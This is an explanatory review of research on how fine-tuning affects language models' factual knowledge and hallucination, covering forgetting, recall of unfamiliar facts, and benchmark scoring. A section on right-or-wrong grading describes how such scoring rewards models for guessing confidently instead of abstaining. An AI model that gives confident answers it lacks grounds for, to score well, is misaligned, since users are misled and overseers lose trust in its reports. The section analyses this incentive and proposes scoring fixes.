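A direct test needs a model that learned a fact, then stopped giving it after further training. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) built such a model. They first pretrained it on invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They then tuned it to answer questions about the same people, which taught it the question format but no new facts. Finally, they tuned it on questions about 20,000 people it had never seen.

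Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of this last stage. To check whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained no answers about that other half, so a model that had lost those facts should have scored close to zero. The model scored nearly 100% when retrained from the point of lowest accuracy and 96% when retrained from the end of training.

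They call such losses spurious forgetting and attribute them to a decline in "task alignment", meaning the model's ability to apply what it knows to a given task. The label leaves something unexplained, since both rounds of tuning used questions and answers about people. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a mechanism. In a small mathematical model, they represent the key for each fact i as

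kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

where μ is a part common to all keys, eᵢ is particular to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Real questions about birthplaces have a common part because they use similar wording. When the model trains on new facts, their errors change the weights, and the common part passes that change on to old facts. To a first approximation, the internal state hₐ of an old fact moves as

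dhₐ/dt = −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average gradient of the loss over the new facts. Every old state therefore moves in the same direction. If the new answers come from one region of the vocabulary, the shift makes the model favour that region, and old facts with answers elsewhere stop coming out. Their positions relative to one another barely change. At the lowest point, most old facts still ranked their correct answer first among the answers in their own region.

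Training on the new facts can later undo the shift. The network rescales each internal state to a fixed size, so a large common shift shrinks the parts that distinguish one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift makes those harder to tell apart too, and further training removes it. In a Transformer trained on synthetic biographies, recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly recovered, although the model was not trained on them again. Subtracting the common shift from the model's outputs eliminated the collapse. A slow decline remained, which Palit and colleagues attribute to changes specific to each fact and regard as real forgetting.

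Palit and colleagues then tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, on documents with new facts and tracked its recall of facts it already knew. When the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, recall of the old facts fell, recovered and then gradually declined. When they were about real products whose manufacturers the model did not know, recall fell and never recovered. Palit and colleagues think the shift persisted because it remained useful, since the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer. Ordinary tuning data probably resembles the product facts more than the random attributes, so continued training alone may not bring hidden facts back.

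In the product experiment, Palit and colleagues took the change that training made to each weight matrix and removed the single direction that accounted for most of it. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of equal size restored none. Removing the whole change would also restore the old facts, because it would return the base model, so they compared models at equal accuracy on the new facts. Once the new facts were partly learned, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy, so the edit did more than undo part of the training.

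### Base and tuned models compared from the inside

The biography and OLMo experiments used training designed to introduce new facts. Du and colleagues instead studied ordinary post-training. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with a supervised fine-tuned version and with Meta's finished assistant, and did the same for Mistral 7B.

Researchers located facts by swapping internal activations between runs. For example, they asked a model whether two statements were true, one true (Paris is in France) and one false (Seattle is in France). They then reran the false statement, replacing the activation at one layer and one token with the corresponding activation from the true statement. If the answer moved towards "TRUE", that position carried relevant information. The maps of important positions were almost the same before and after tuning, with correlations between 0.979 and 0.998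 for the Llama models on seven sets of statements, including one made from facts in the tuning data.

Copying activations from the base model into the tuned model nearly always worked, while copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that tuned models can still use the old representations of facts but have also developed new ones. They also trained a probe on the base model to separate true statements from false ones. On the tuned Llama models, its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of a probe trained on those models. Tuning considerably changed the activations associated with refusing harmful requests, but such refusals are different from abstaining for lack of knowledge, so this result does not show that tuning changed the models' willingness to guess.

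These findings fit the fixed-store view, but they cannot show that every fact survived. The maps are averages over many statements, so a model could lose some rare facts without changing which positions matter on average. The method also sets the lower half of the values to zero before it compares maps, which hides small differences. Most of the statements concern simple facts, such as which country a city is in, which tuning is least likely to damage.

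### When tuning goes beyond style

*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* supports the fixed-store view for light tuning and challenges it for heavier tuning. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) tuned LLaMA 2 and other base models on sets of 1,000 to 326,000 examples, either by training all the weights or with LoRA. For each token in a tuned model's responses, they checked how the base model ranked it in the same context. They call a token unshifted if the base model also ranked it first, and shifted if the base model ranked it below third.

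With LoRA, most tokens were the ones the base model would have chosen. The differences were mostly in the first 5% of each sentence and in stylistic words such as "However" and "typically". Using up to 326 times as many examples did not significantly change the quality of the responses. This is close to what the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. With full tuning, the differences were larger and spread through the whole sentence, and the responses were less accurate. A model tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples scored higher for factuality than one fully tuned on 326,000. On medical questions, LoRA tuning on general instructions beat full tuning on 52,000 medical examples.

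Ghosh and colleagues conclude that full tuning degrades knowledge. They also report that about 81% of the words beginning with a shifted token occurred somewhere in the tuning data, and suggest that the model borrows wrong details from similar examples. The overlap is weak evidence of this, since a large dataset contains most common words. Their examples are stronger evidence, because some of the false details in the responses did come from the tuning set.

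The drop in factuality does not necessarily mean that facts were erased. GPT-4 and human experts rated complete responses, and the researchers did not check beforehand which facts the base model knew, so the errors could come from losing answers it once had, inventing facts, or both. The researchers also used the same learning rate for full tuning and LoRA. Palit and colleagues found that higher learning rates deepened the temporary collapse of old facts, so some of the damage in full tuning could be loss of access rather than erasure. Kaplan and colleagues also observed forgetting with LoRA, so LoRA does not reliably prevent it.

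Kaplan and colleagues' results ruled out a strict version of the view, since tuning added facts to their model. The slow erosion in Palit and colleagues' experiments indicates that tuning can also remove facts. A weaker version remains plausible, in which light tuning leaves most facts in place and many answers that disappear early in training are still recoverable.

### Lost facts and unreachable facts

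It is hard to tell how much the weaker version explains because the size of "the store" depends on how it is measured. Gekhman and colleagues put Gemma's knowledge of the Volvo bus at 3/8, 5/8 or complete, depending on how they scored the answers. SliCK's categories also depend on its prompts.

Suppose a base model gives a sculptor's birthplace correctly under seven of ten prompts, and the tuned model gives it under none. The weights may have lost the link between the sculptor and the city, or the link may remain while tuning has made other cities more likely whenever someone asks for a birthplace. More prompts of the same kind will not distinguish these explanations, because a general bias towards other cities would also make the model answer all of them wrongly.

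The retraining test of Zheng and colleagues could separate these cases if researchers added a comparison group. They would collect questions that a real model could answer before tuning but not after, and questions of the same type, equally easy to guess, that the base model could never answer. They would then briefly retrain the tuned model on other facts it had known, leaving out both groups and anything that implied their answers. If the retrained model answered 70% of the lost questions and 5% of the never-known ones, most of the lost facts must still have been in the weights. If it answered 5% of each, the test would have found no sign of them.

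A negative result would be less conclusive than a positive one, because a stronger method might still find the facts. Measuring how fast the model relearns them would help. Psychologists since Ebbinghaus have used faster relearning as a sign of memories that people cannot recall, and Palit and colleagues note that early neural networks showed the same effect. If a tuned model relearned its lost facts in fewer steps than comparable facts it had never known, some trace of them must have survived, even if no prompt could elicit them.

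## The view that invention comes from pretraining, sampling and scoring

A model often gives an answer even when it never learned the relevant fact. Unlike a fact the model has lost, which may leave a trace that relearning can reveal, a fact it never learned leaves no trace. According to one explanation, the facts in the tuning data contribute only a little to these invented answers. On this view, models learn in pretraining to fill gaps with something plausible, sampling makes them build on what they have made up, and developers then grade them in a way that rewards guessing.

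### Base models answer by default

The base version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, gives the name Sergei Ivanov when prompted for the president of Russia in 2080. The instruction-tuned version replies that it doesn't know.

The base model answers a question by predicting how the text would continue. Its pretraining data include fiction and forecasts as well as accurate reports, and a document that mentions the Russian president of 2080 probably names one. Sampling always produces some next token, so "I don't know" appears only when those words are a likely continuation. When the prompt suggests that the text comes from a system that never hallucinates, the base model often says "I don't know" for 2080 and still names the president for 2018. The base model can therefore already distinguish the two questions, but its answers don't reflect the difference by default.

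In this case tuning reduced invention. But the example is easy, because a model can work out that nobody knows who will be president in 2080. A question about an obscure sculptor's birthplace contains no such clue, since somebody does know the answer.

### Why true training text still leads to false output

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and a colleague (2026) prove that pretraining pushes a model towards errors even if every sentence in its training data is true. They compare generating valid text with sorting given texts into valid ones and errors, a task that statisticians understand better. The same four researchers published an earlier version of the argument in a 2025 preprint.

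Any language model can do the sorting. Let V be the set of valid texts, E the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| their sizes. A text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. Half the test texts come from the same source as the training data, and half are errors picked at random. If err_sort is the share of texts that the model sorts wrongly, and err the probability that it generates an error, then

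err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the source.

The proof handles the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. If an error lies above the threshold, the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is at least twice its weight in the sorting test. If a valid text lies below the threshold, the model has given it too low a probability. A calibrated model generates texts below the threshold about as often as they occur in the source. Few of the texts below the threshold are valid, so most of those the model generates are errors.

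The bound can be very close to the actual error rate. Suppose the model knows nothing about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability, 1/365, is just below that, so the model sorts every date as invalid, including the true one. Valid texts make up half the test, so err_sort is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

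Pretraining keeps δ small because, if δ were not zero, the model could lower its loss by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together. Vempala and his co-authors reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the training data alone. Let N be the number of training examples and s the share of them that answer a question answered nowhere else in the data. With a probability of at least 99%,

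err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Suppose the data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. Then s is 0.2, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015. A calibrated model must therefore get at least 18% of birthdays wrong when the questions come from the same source. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be about 0.9 and the bound would be useless.

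Single appearances matter because, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the recorded birthdays appear once, about a fifth of further questions will concern people who are missing from the data. The errors come mainly from questions about these people. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to s, so a model can remember a birthday it saw once without contradicting the theorem.

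The bound fits the observation that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since capitals appear many times in the training data. It fits references to books and articles less well. Publications are usually mentioned several times, so the bound for them should be low, but models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models do this because they represent the facts poorly, a possibility their more general theorem allows for.

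Adding some "I don't know" replies to the training data would not remove the errors. As in Gao's argument about demonstrators, a model that matches the data abstains at the same rate as the data, regardless of which facts it has learned. A model could avoid all errors by memorizing every birthday in the data and declining to answer about the missing fifth. But if everyone in the source gives a date, this model's δ would be 0.2, which cancels the bound. The pretraining loss discourages this solution because the model would assign zero probability to the missing people's true birthdays.

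### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The bound covers only calibrated models, so later training could avoid it. Vempala said in his talk that such training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The second half of the argument is about why this has not happened.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with probability c of being right therefore scores c points on average if it answers and none if it abstains. Guessing someone's birthday at random scores an average of 1/365 of a point. Over 1,000 such questions, guessing scores about 2.7 points and produces about 997 false answers, while abstaining scores zero.

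If each wrong answer loses L points, the expected score for answering becomes c − L(1 − c), which is above zero only when c is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score at a 10% chance | At 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.60 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
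| 9 | 90% | −8.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Penalizing errors is an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question also state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it, and that developers apply this to the main benchmarks instead of creating more hallucination tests. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

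They also tested whether the choice of score would encourage developers to adopt a simple remedy, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With GPT-5, this reduced correct answers on SimpleQA from 49% to 42%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. But the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. When the questions stated a penalty of one point, the remedy raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and it also helped the other three models, from Google, xAI and Anthropic.

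Stating the penalty was not enough to prevent overconfidence. With penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering. If they had been guessing only because the scoring rewarded it, they would have stopped. Either the models misjudged their chances of being right, or earlier training had made them so inclined to answer that an instruction could not fully override it.

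### What the argument implies for tuning

Vempala and his co-authors say in their 2025 preprint that later training reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions, but that current methods may make other hallucinations worse. They think further progress will be hard while benchmarks reward guessing. The influence of benchmarks is partly indirect, since developers use the scores to choose between models, data and methods. OpenAI acknowledges in its post about the preprint that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Scoring has a more direct effect in reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks, where the reward often depends only on whether the final answer is right.

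The evidence for this part of the argument is therefore incomplete. The benchmark experiment shows which score would favour a remedy, but it involved no training, so it does not show that a model trained or selected under one scoring rule invents more than the same model under another. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely say how serious an error would be, so a model that abstains well when told the penalty might still guess in ordinary use.

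The theorem about pretraining also gives less reason than it first appears to rule out tuning as a cause of hallucination. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the same kind of loss, and the version of the theorem with prompts treats the training data as a set of valid dialogues, which describes an instruction-tuning set better than it describes web pages. The calculation of δ therefore applies to tuning too. If the base model knows every answer in the tuning set, a model that answers those questions and abstains on all others fits the set perfectly. If a fifth of the answers are unfamiliar and the model abstains on those, its δ is 0.2, and training will push it towards answering. This is essentially Schulman's argument in terms of calibration, and it has the same gap, because a model can also lower its loss by memorising the unfamiliar answers.

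### A model that trusts its own inventions

The LessWrong post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* proposes how instruction tuning could encourage invention even when the tuning data contains no unfamiliar facts. The argument starts from a difference between the text a model is trained on and the text it generates.

Suppose a training document begins with a Princeton physicist calling a method the state of the art in an obscure field. A reader who has never heard of the method can still infer that it is probably the best available and that the rest of the document will treat it that way. A model that makes the same inference predicts the rest of the document better. Over many documents, it learns to treat unfamiliar claims as information about the world.

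The model predicts each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated. If it invents the name of a method, it continues as though a knowledgeable author had written that name. Ortega and colleagues described the same mistake in their two-box example, where the model treated its own guess as evidence of where the prize was.

According to the post, instruction tuning strengthens the effect because it resembles a prompt describing the model as a highly capable expert. Developers want the model's best answer instead of a typical one from the internet, so they train it on high-quality replies, and it learns to write like an expert in whatever the user asks about. Such an expert would know the method's name and have no reason to stop halfway and withdraw it. The better the model imitates this expert, the more it treats its own inventions as reliable.

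The effect would occur even if all the tuning answers stated facts the base model already knew. The post does not claim this is the only cause, and it also makes Schulman's point that annotators who don't know what the model knows will train it to bluff.

The argument is plausible, but the post reports no experiment. It applies best to long answers, such as a biography that builds on an invented birthplace. A one-word answer has no earlier invention to build on, although imitating an expert could still make "I don't know" less likely. One reader of the post pointed to a case in which o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, began to state a fact it had not yet worked out, then corrected itself and went back to derive it. If that behaviour is common, further training can weaken the effect.

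Researchers could test the argument by tuning two copies of a base model on the same known facts, one with confident expert answers and the other with plainer ones. They would then give both models biographies that open with the same false statement. If the post is right, the model tuned on expert answers should build on the statement more often and correct it less often.

### Wrong answers when the model has the facts

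Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested another way pretraining might produce errors. They propose that common associations can override the facts a question depends on. For example, a user might describe a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and ask whether the description fits Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The answer is Fermi, but a model may answer Einstein because he is so strongly associated with special relativity.

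The researchers wrote 2,925 questions of this kind about pairs of similar scientists. They also asked each model two separate questions about the decisive fact, to check whether the model knew it. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, answered both separate questions correctly in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors.

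This is good evidence that a model can fail to use a fact it can state. The evidence that frequency in pretraining causes the failure is much weaker. Hu and colleagues could not examine the models' pretraining data. Their theorem assumes that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, which comes close to assuming that the model ignores the decisive fact. They also used Wikipedia to measure how famous each scientist was, and every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. They conclude that the associations must be more specific, linking a person to a particular award or institution, but they did not measure those links.

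The errors also differ from invented answers, because the questions offered two names and no option to abstain, and in many cases the model had the relevant facts. The study tested only tuned models, so the errors cannot be counted as lost answers, and the results cannot show whether tuning made the errors more or less common.

### Two tuned models from the same base

Pretraining cannot explain why two tuned models behave differently if they started from the same base model. Nor can scoring, if the researchers train both in the same way and do not use benchmark results to choose between them. Wee and Baghdadi tuned two such versions of LLaMA 7B, which differed only in their training targets.

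This view can explain part of the gap between the two models' wrong answers, because one model's tuning set contained fewer refusals. An expert tone in only one tuning set could have a similar effect. But the view could not explain a gap between two models whose tuning sets matched in refusals and style and differed only in whether the base model had already learned the facts.

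## Whether learning unfamiliar facts spoils familiar ones

To test whether unfamiliar training answers do harm, researchers have to change how familiar the answers are and keep everything else the same. Gekhman and colleagues did this in the study that introduced SliCK. They started every run from the same base model and kept the number, format and topics of the training questions constant. In the main runs, none of the training answers was a refusal. Pretraining and style therefore can't explain the differences between the tuned models. The researchers counted only correct answers, so their results are mainly evidence about the loss of correct answers.

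### Equal training sets with different shares of Unknown facts

The training questions covered 12 relations, or kinds of fact, such as where a place is or whom someone is married to. These were chosen at random from the 24 in EntityQuestions. Gekhman and colleagues made sets of 6,142 questions and varied the proportion about Unknown facts. PaLM 2-S could already answer the rest. Within a set, every relation had the same share of Unknown facts. Otherwise, the sets with more Unknown facts would also have had more questions about birthplaces, which were often Unknown.

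All the facts were real, because the researchers worried that invented ones might have different effects. The subject of a new fact has usually appeared in the model's earlier training, so facts about invented people would represent only a small part of what tuning can add. An invented birthplace for a real person could contradict one the model had already learned, and the experiment would then test how the model corrects a fact instead of how it learns a new one.

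The researchers trained all the model's weights for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set. By then the model answered every training question correctly, which they call convergence. They compared the model at this point with the model at early stopping, the epoch when it was most accurate on a separate set of questions, which came after 5 to 10 epochs.

The model learned the Unknown training questions much more slowly than the Known ones. At early stopping, it answered most of the Known questions correctly but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. As it learned the rest of the Unknown questions, its accuracy on test questions fell.

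Models trained on sets with more Unknown facts had lower test accuracy at every length of training. This could have been because they had fewer Known facts to learn from, since all the sets were the same size. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown facts from each set and trained again on what was left. At early stopping, accuracy was almost unchanged, so the Unknown facts had neither helped nor hurt. At convergence, the models trained with Unknown facts were clearly less accurate than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts. Training to convergence on Known facts alone lowered accuracy very little, so the length of training was not harmful in itself.

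They also trained models on one category at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at early stopping and then at convergence. The "natural mix" has the same proportions as EntityQuestions.

| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 |
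| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 |

The largest loss was on HighlyKnown questions, which the base model had answered correctly under every prompt. After training on Unknown facts alone, accuracy on these questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The test set contained 2,464 of them, so the model gave about 980 fewer right answers. It also gave about 440 fewer on MaybeKnown questions and about 200 more on the other two categories combined. Overall accuracy fell by only 11.7 points, partly because a third of the test questions were Unknown and the model already got almost all of those wrong.

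Training on WeaklyKnown facts also did harm, though less. The damage is therefore not limited to training on facts that the model lacks altogether.

### A formula for the damage

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the runs with a linear regression, which predicts test accuracy from the training questions the model has learned to answer:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × N_Kn/|D| − 8.3 × N_Unk/|D|

N_Kn and N_Unk are the numbers of Known and Unknown training questions that the model answers correctly, and |D| is the size of the training set. Learning a Known example raises the predicted accuracy by roughly as much as learning an Unknown one lowers it. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across training sets and epochs.

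Take a set that is half Known and half Unknown, and suppose that at early stopping the model has learned all of the Known half and a tenth of the Unknown half. The predicted accuracy is

36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 − 8.3 × 0.05 = 40.1

At convergence it has learned both halves, and the prediction is

36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 − 8.3 × 0.5 = 36.4

The measured values were 43.0 and 38.8. The formula's predictions are two to three points too low at both stages, but the predicted fall of 3.7 points is close to the actual 4.2. The formula does worse for a set containing only Unknown facts, predicting 28.6 at convergence when the model scored 25.8, so a straight line describes the damage only roughly.

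The researchers fitted the formula to these same runs, so the agreement is not an independent test either. The regression also cannot fully separate the effect of learning Unknown facts from the effect of longer training, because the model learns most of those facts late. Removing the Unknown facts and retraining gives better evidence that they cause the harm.

### Losses on kinds of question not used in training

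The harm also extended to relations that did not appear in training. Gekhman and colleagues had set aside the other 12 relations and removed five that were too similar to the training relations, such as place of death, which is closely connected with place of birth. The remaining seven included who founded an organisation, who wrote a book and which company makes a product.

On these questions the regression gave

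Accuracy = 36.2 + 3.2 × N_Kn/|D| − 3.0 × N_Unk/|D|

Learning the Unknown half of a half-and-half set should therefore lower accuracy by 1.5 points on relations not used in training, compared with about 4.2 on the relations that were. The largest drop was about 6 points, compared with 14. Gekhman and colleagues take the drop on relations not used in training as further evidence that the model learned a general behaviour of giving answers not grounded in its knowledge. They point out that training on where places are can lead to errors about who founded something.

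The result shows that the harm spreads, but it doesn't prove that a guessing habit is the cause. To explain the lost answers, the habit would also have to disrupt the model's recall of facts it used to get right, which is a stronger claim than Schulman's or Goldberg's.

Other explanations also predict some transfer. Even when the questions differ in topic, they share a short instruction and a short-answer format. In Palit and colleagues' model, learning new facts shifts the language model's internal state, and these shared features carry the shift over to old facts. Interference could also affect other relations if their facts are stored in some of the same weights as the new ones.

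The single-category results suggest that a model might learn to move away from its first choice, which is different from learning to answer without knowledge. In every WeaklyKnown or Unknown training example, the base model's preferred answer was wrong, and the model trained on thousands of these examples. If it learned to avoid its first choice, accuracy would fall where that choice had been right and rise where a less likely answer was right. The table shows both changes, but the study did not test this explanation.

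Examining the wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations. If a general shift is responsible, a model trained on many place names might answer a question about a founder with a place, whereas a model that has learned to guess should name a plausible person. Gekhman and colleagues measured only whether the answers were correct.

### The best-known facts are not the best examples

Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6% at early stopping, against 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts, the most familiar ones. Most of the advantage was on MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was almost ten points higher. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions was practically the same.

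This counts against the idea that tuning teaches only a style. Both sets had the same number of questions in the same format, and the HighlyKnown answers showed the style just as clearly. The model must have learned something more from the MaybeKnown examples, apparently how to recall facts it could not yet produce reliably. It can learn little of this from HighlyKnown examples, because it already gives their answers.

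The finding is easier to reconcile with the idea that tuning leaves a model's store of facts unchanged than with the strict superficial alignment hypothesis. The test facts were not in the tuning data, and the base model could already produce them sometimes, so tuning seems to have improved the model's access to them.

Even tuning on MaybeKnown facts can make a model less reliable on facts it knew well. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to tune two models on MaybeKnown facts alone and then reclassified the other facts. In Qwen2-7B, 21% of the facts that had been HighlyKnown fell to a lower category, and in LLaMA3-8B 14% did. Just over half of those facts in Qwen and nearly all of them in LLaMA fell only to MaybeKnown, so the models could still recall them under some prompts. But 3% of Qwen's Unknown facts and 8% of LLaMA's rose to MaybeKnown or better, although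 neither model had trained on them.

Some facts change category by chance because the test uses random prompts and samples. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the classification on the untuned models and concluded that tuning caused a significant part of the change.

### How soon the damage begins

Gekhman and colleagues used only one model, partly because sorting the facts took more than 15 million model runs. They trained it only on questions with answers of a few words, and for much longer than usual. Either stopping training early or filtering out Unknown facts worked as a simple precaution in their experiment, but they note that a single stopping point may not suit a mixture of many tasks.

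Kaplan and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% after one or two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned Unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. When the training set contained only Known facts, accuracy stayed level.

In other experiments the damage came much earlier. For *How do language models learn facts?*, researchers trained a small Transformer with 44 million weights on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested it on each person with sentence patterns they had not used in that person's training biographies, so it could not succeed by repeating memorised sentences. The model first learned how common each attribute value was, then made little progress for a while, and finally learned which values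 belonged to which person.

They compared the Transformer's loss on unseen people with that of an ideal model that uses only how common each value is, with no information about individuals. Suppose there are 50 equally common universities. The ideal model gives each a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 3.9. A model that gives 0.9 to one wrong university and divides the rest equally among the others has a loss of 6.2. By this measure, the Transformer became overconfident about unseen people at the same time as it began to learn facts about individuals. It was still less confident about unseen people than about those in its training data.

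Because of this overconfidence, the model has to unlearn its wrong predictions about new people before it can learn the right ones. When it was later tuned on new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred training steps, and adding more new people made the collapse worse. The model retained some correct answers about the original people.

The researchers then tried replay, which mixes biographies of the original people into the tuning data. Replay didn't prevent the first drop, but it reduced the final loss and helped the model relearn what it had lost. Tuning on people the model had already seen caused no such collapse. In one test, tuning on about 120,000 people who had appeared only rarely in the original training raised the model's accuracy on them from about 50% to almost 70%.

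The early collapse seems to conflict with the finding that Unknown facts are neutral at early stopping, since PaLM 2-S had already trained for roughly 240 to 480 steps by then. One possible explanation is that the Known facts in most of Gekhman and colleagues' training sets protected other known facts, as replay does. PaLM 2-S also had to learn the question format in those first epochs, and the gain from this could hide a small loss. However, even when trained only on Unknown facts, it answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly at early stopping. Broad pretraining may have made its knowledge harder to disrupt than that of a small model trained only on biographies.

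### When one kind of fact is entirely new

How unfamiliar facts are distributed across a training set also matters. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) created 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a main subject of study. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them and kept 1,000 of those for testing. They then tuned one model on questions about the other 1,000 familiar people and compared it with four others, each time replacing one kind of fact with facts about the people missing from the biographies.

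| Kind of fact replaced | Accuracy on that kind with familiar training facts | Accuracy with unfamiliar training facts |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Subject of study | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy on the other kinds of fact fell only slightly. On real questions from EntityQuestions, it fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

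The main results come from training for three epochs, after which the model had learned about half of the unfamiliar facts. Accuracy on the affected kind of fact also fell by about half, on average, after one, five and 20 epochs. Early stopping would therefore have offered much less protection than it did for PaLM 2-S. Dang and colleagues found even larger falls after a single epoch: 81% of the original accuracy in Qwen3-8B and 74% in Qwen2.5-32B. With real facts from EntityQuestions, the fall in Qwen3-8B was 37%.

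They also varied the share of unfamiliar facts within one kind. When they kept the familiar facts, accuracy fell slowly until the unfamiliar ones dominated, but when they removed the familiar facts, accuracy fell sharply with only a few unfamiliar ones. A small block of questions whose answers are all new may therefore do more harm than the same number of new facts spread among familiar ones. In Gekhman and colleagues' mixed sets, every relation included some Known facts.

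But these comparisons probably overstate the harm. A model that trains on unfamiliar birth years also misses practice in recalling familiar ones, and that practice improves its answers. A fairer comparison would be with a model that trains on the other three kinds of fact and no birth years. The model's starting accuracies were also only 44% to 65%, so it could not recall many of the test facts even though it had seen them in the biographies.

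### What spreads, and to which questions

A model can also give a newly learned answer where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call this priming. With the help of a language model, they wrote 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain true facts to scrambled words, that each contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion" or "electrician". They inserted one text at a time into the ordinary training of PaLM 2, Gemma or Llama models and checked whether its keyword became more likely in unrelated sentences.

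For a keyword w, the priming score is the average change in its probability over a set of test sentences t:

S = average over t of P_after(w | t) / P_before(w | t)

One text claimed that people associate joy with vermilion. After training on it, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. A high score does not always mean that the answers change. If a word's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the score is 100, but the word is still very rare. Here, though, "vermilion" replaced answers the model had been confident in.

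The keyword's probability before training predicted how far it would spread. Priming was common below a probability of about 0.001, and there was very little above that. Three exposures were enough to produce this pattern, even with 20 training steps between them. Sun and colleagues then rewrote the 48 texts with the strongest effects, adding sentences before the surprising word to make it more predictable. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original texts. Priming therefore seems to happen partly because the new fact is unexpected, although the researchers could not explain how.

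They also found that learning a text did not require priming. When they discarded the largest 8% of the weight changes in PaLM 2, the median priming score fell by 96%, but the model still remembered the text.

Priming could explain how learning new answers displaces old ones on related questions. It explains the losses on unseen relations less fully, because a colour learned from one text spread mostly to other sentences about colours and much less to sentences about jobs or countries. Priming also doesn't resemble a guessing habit, because it spreads one particular answer.

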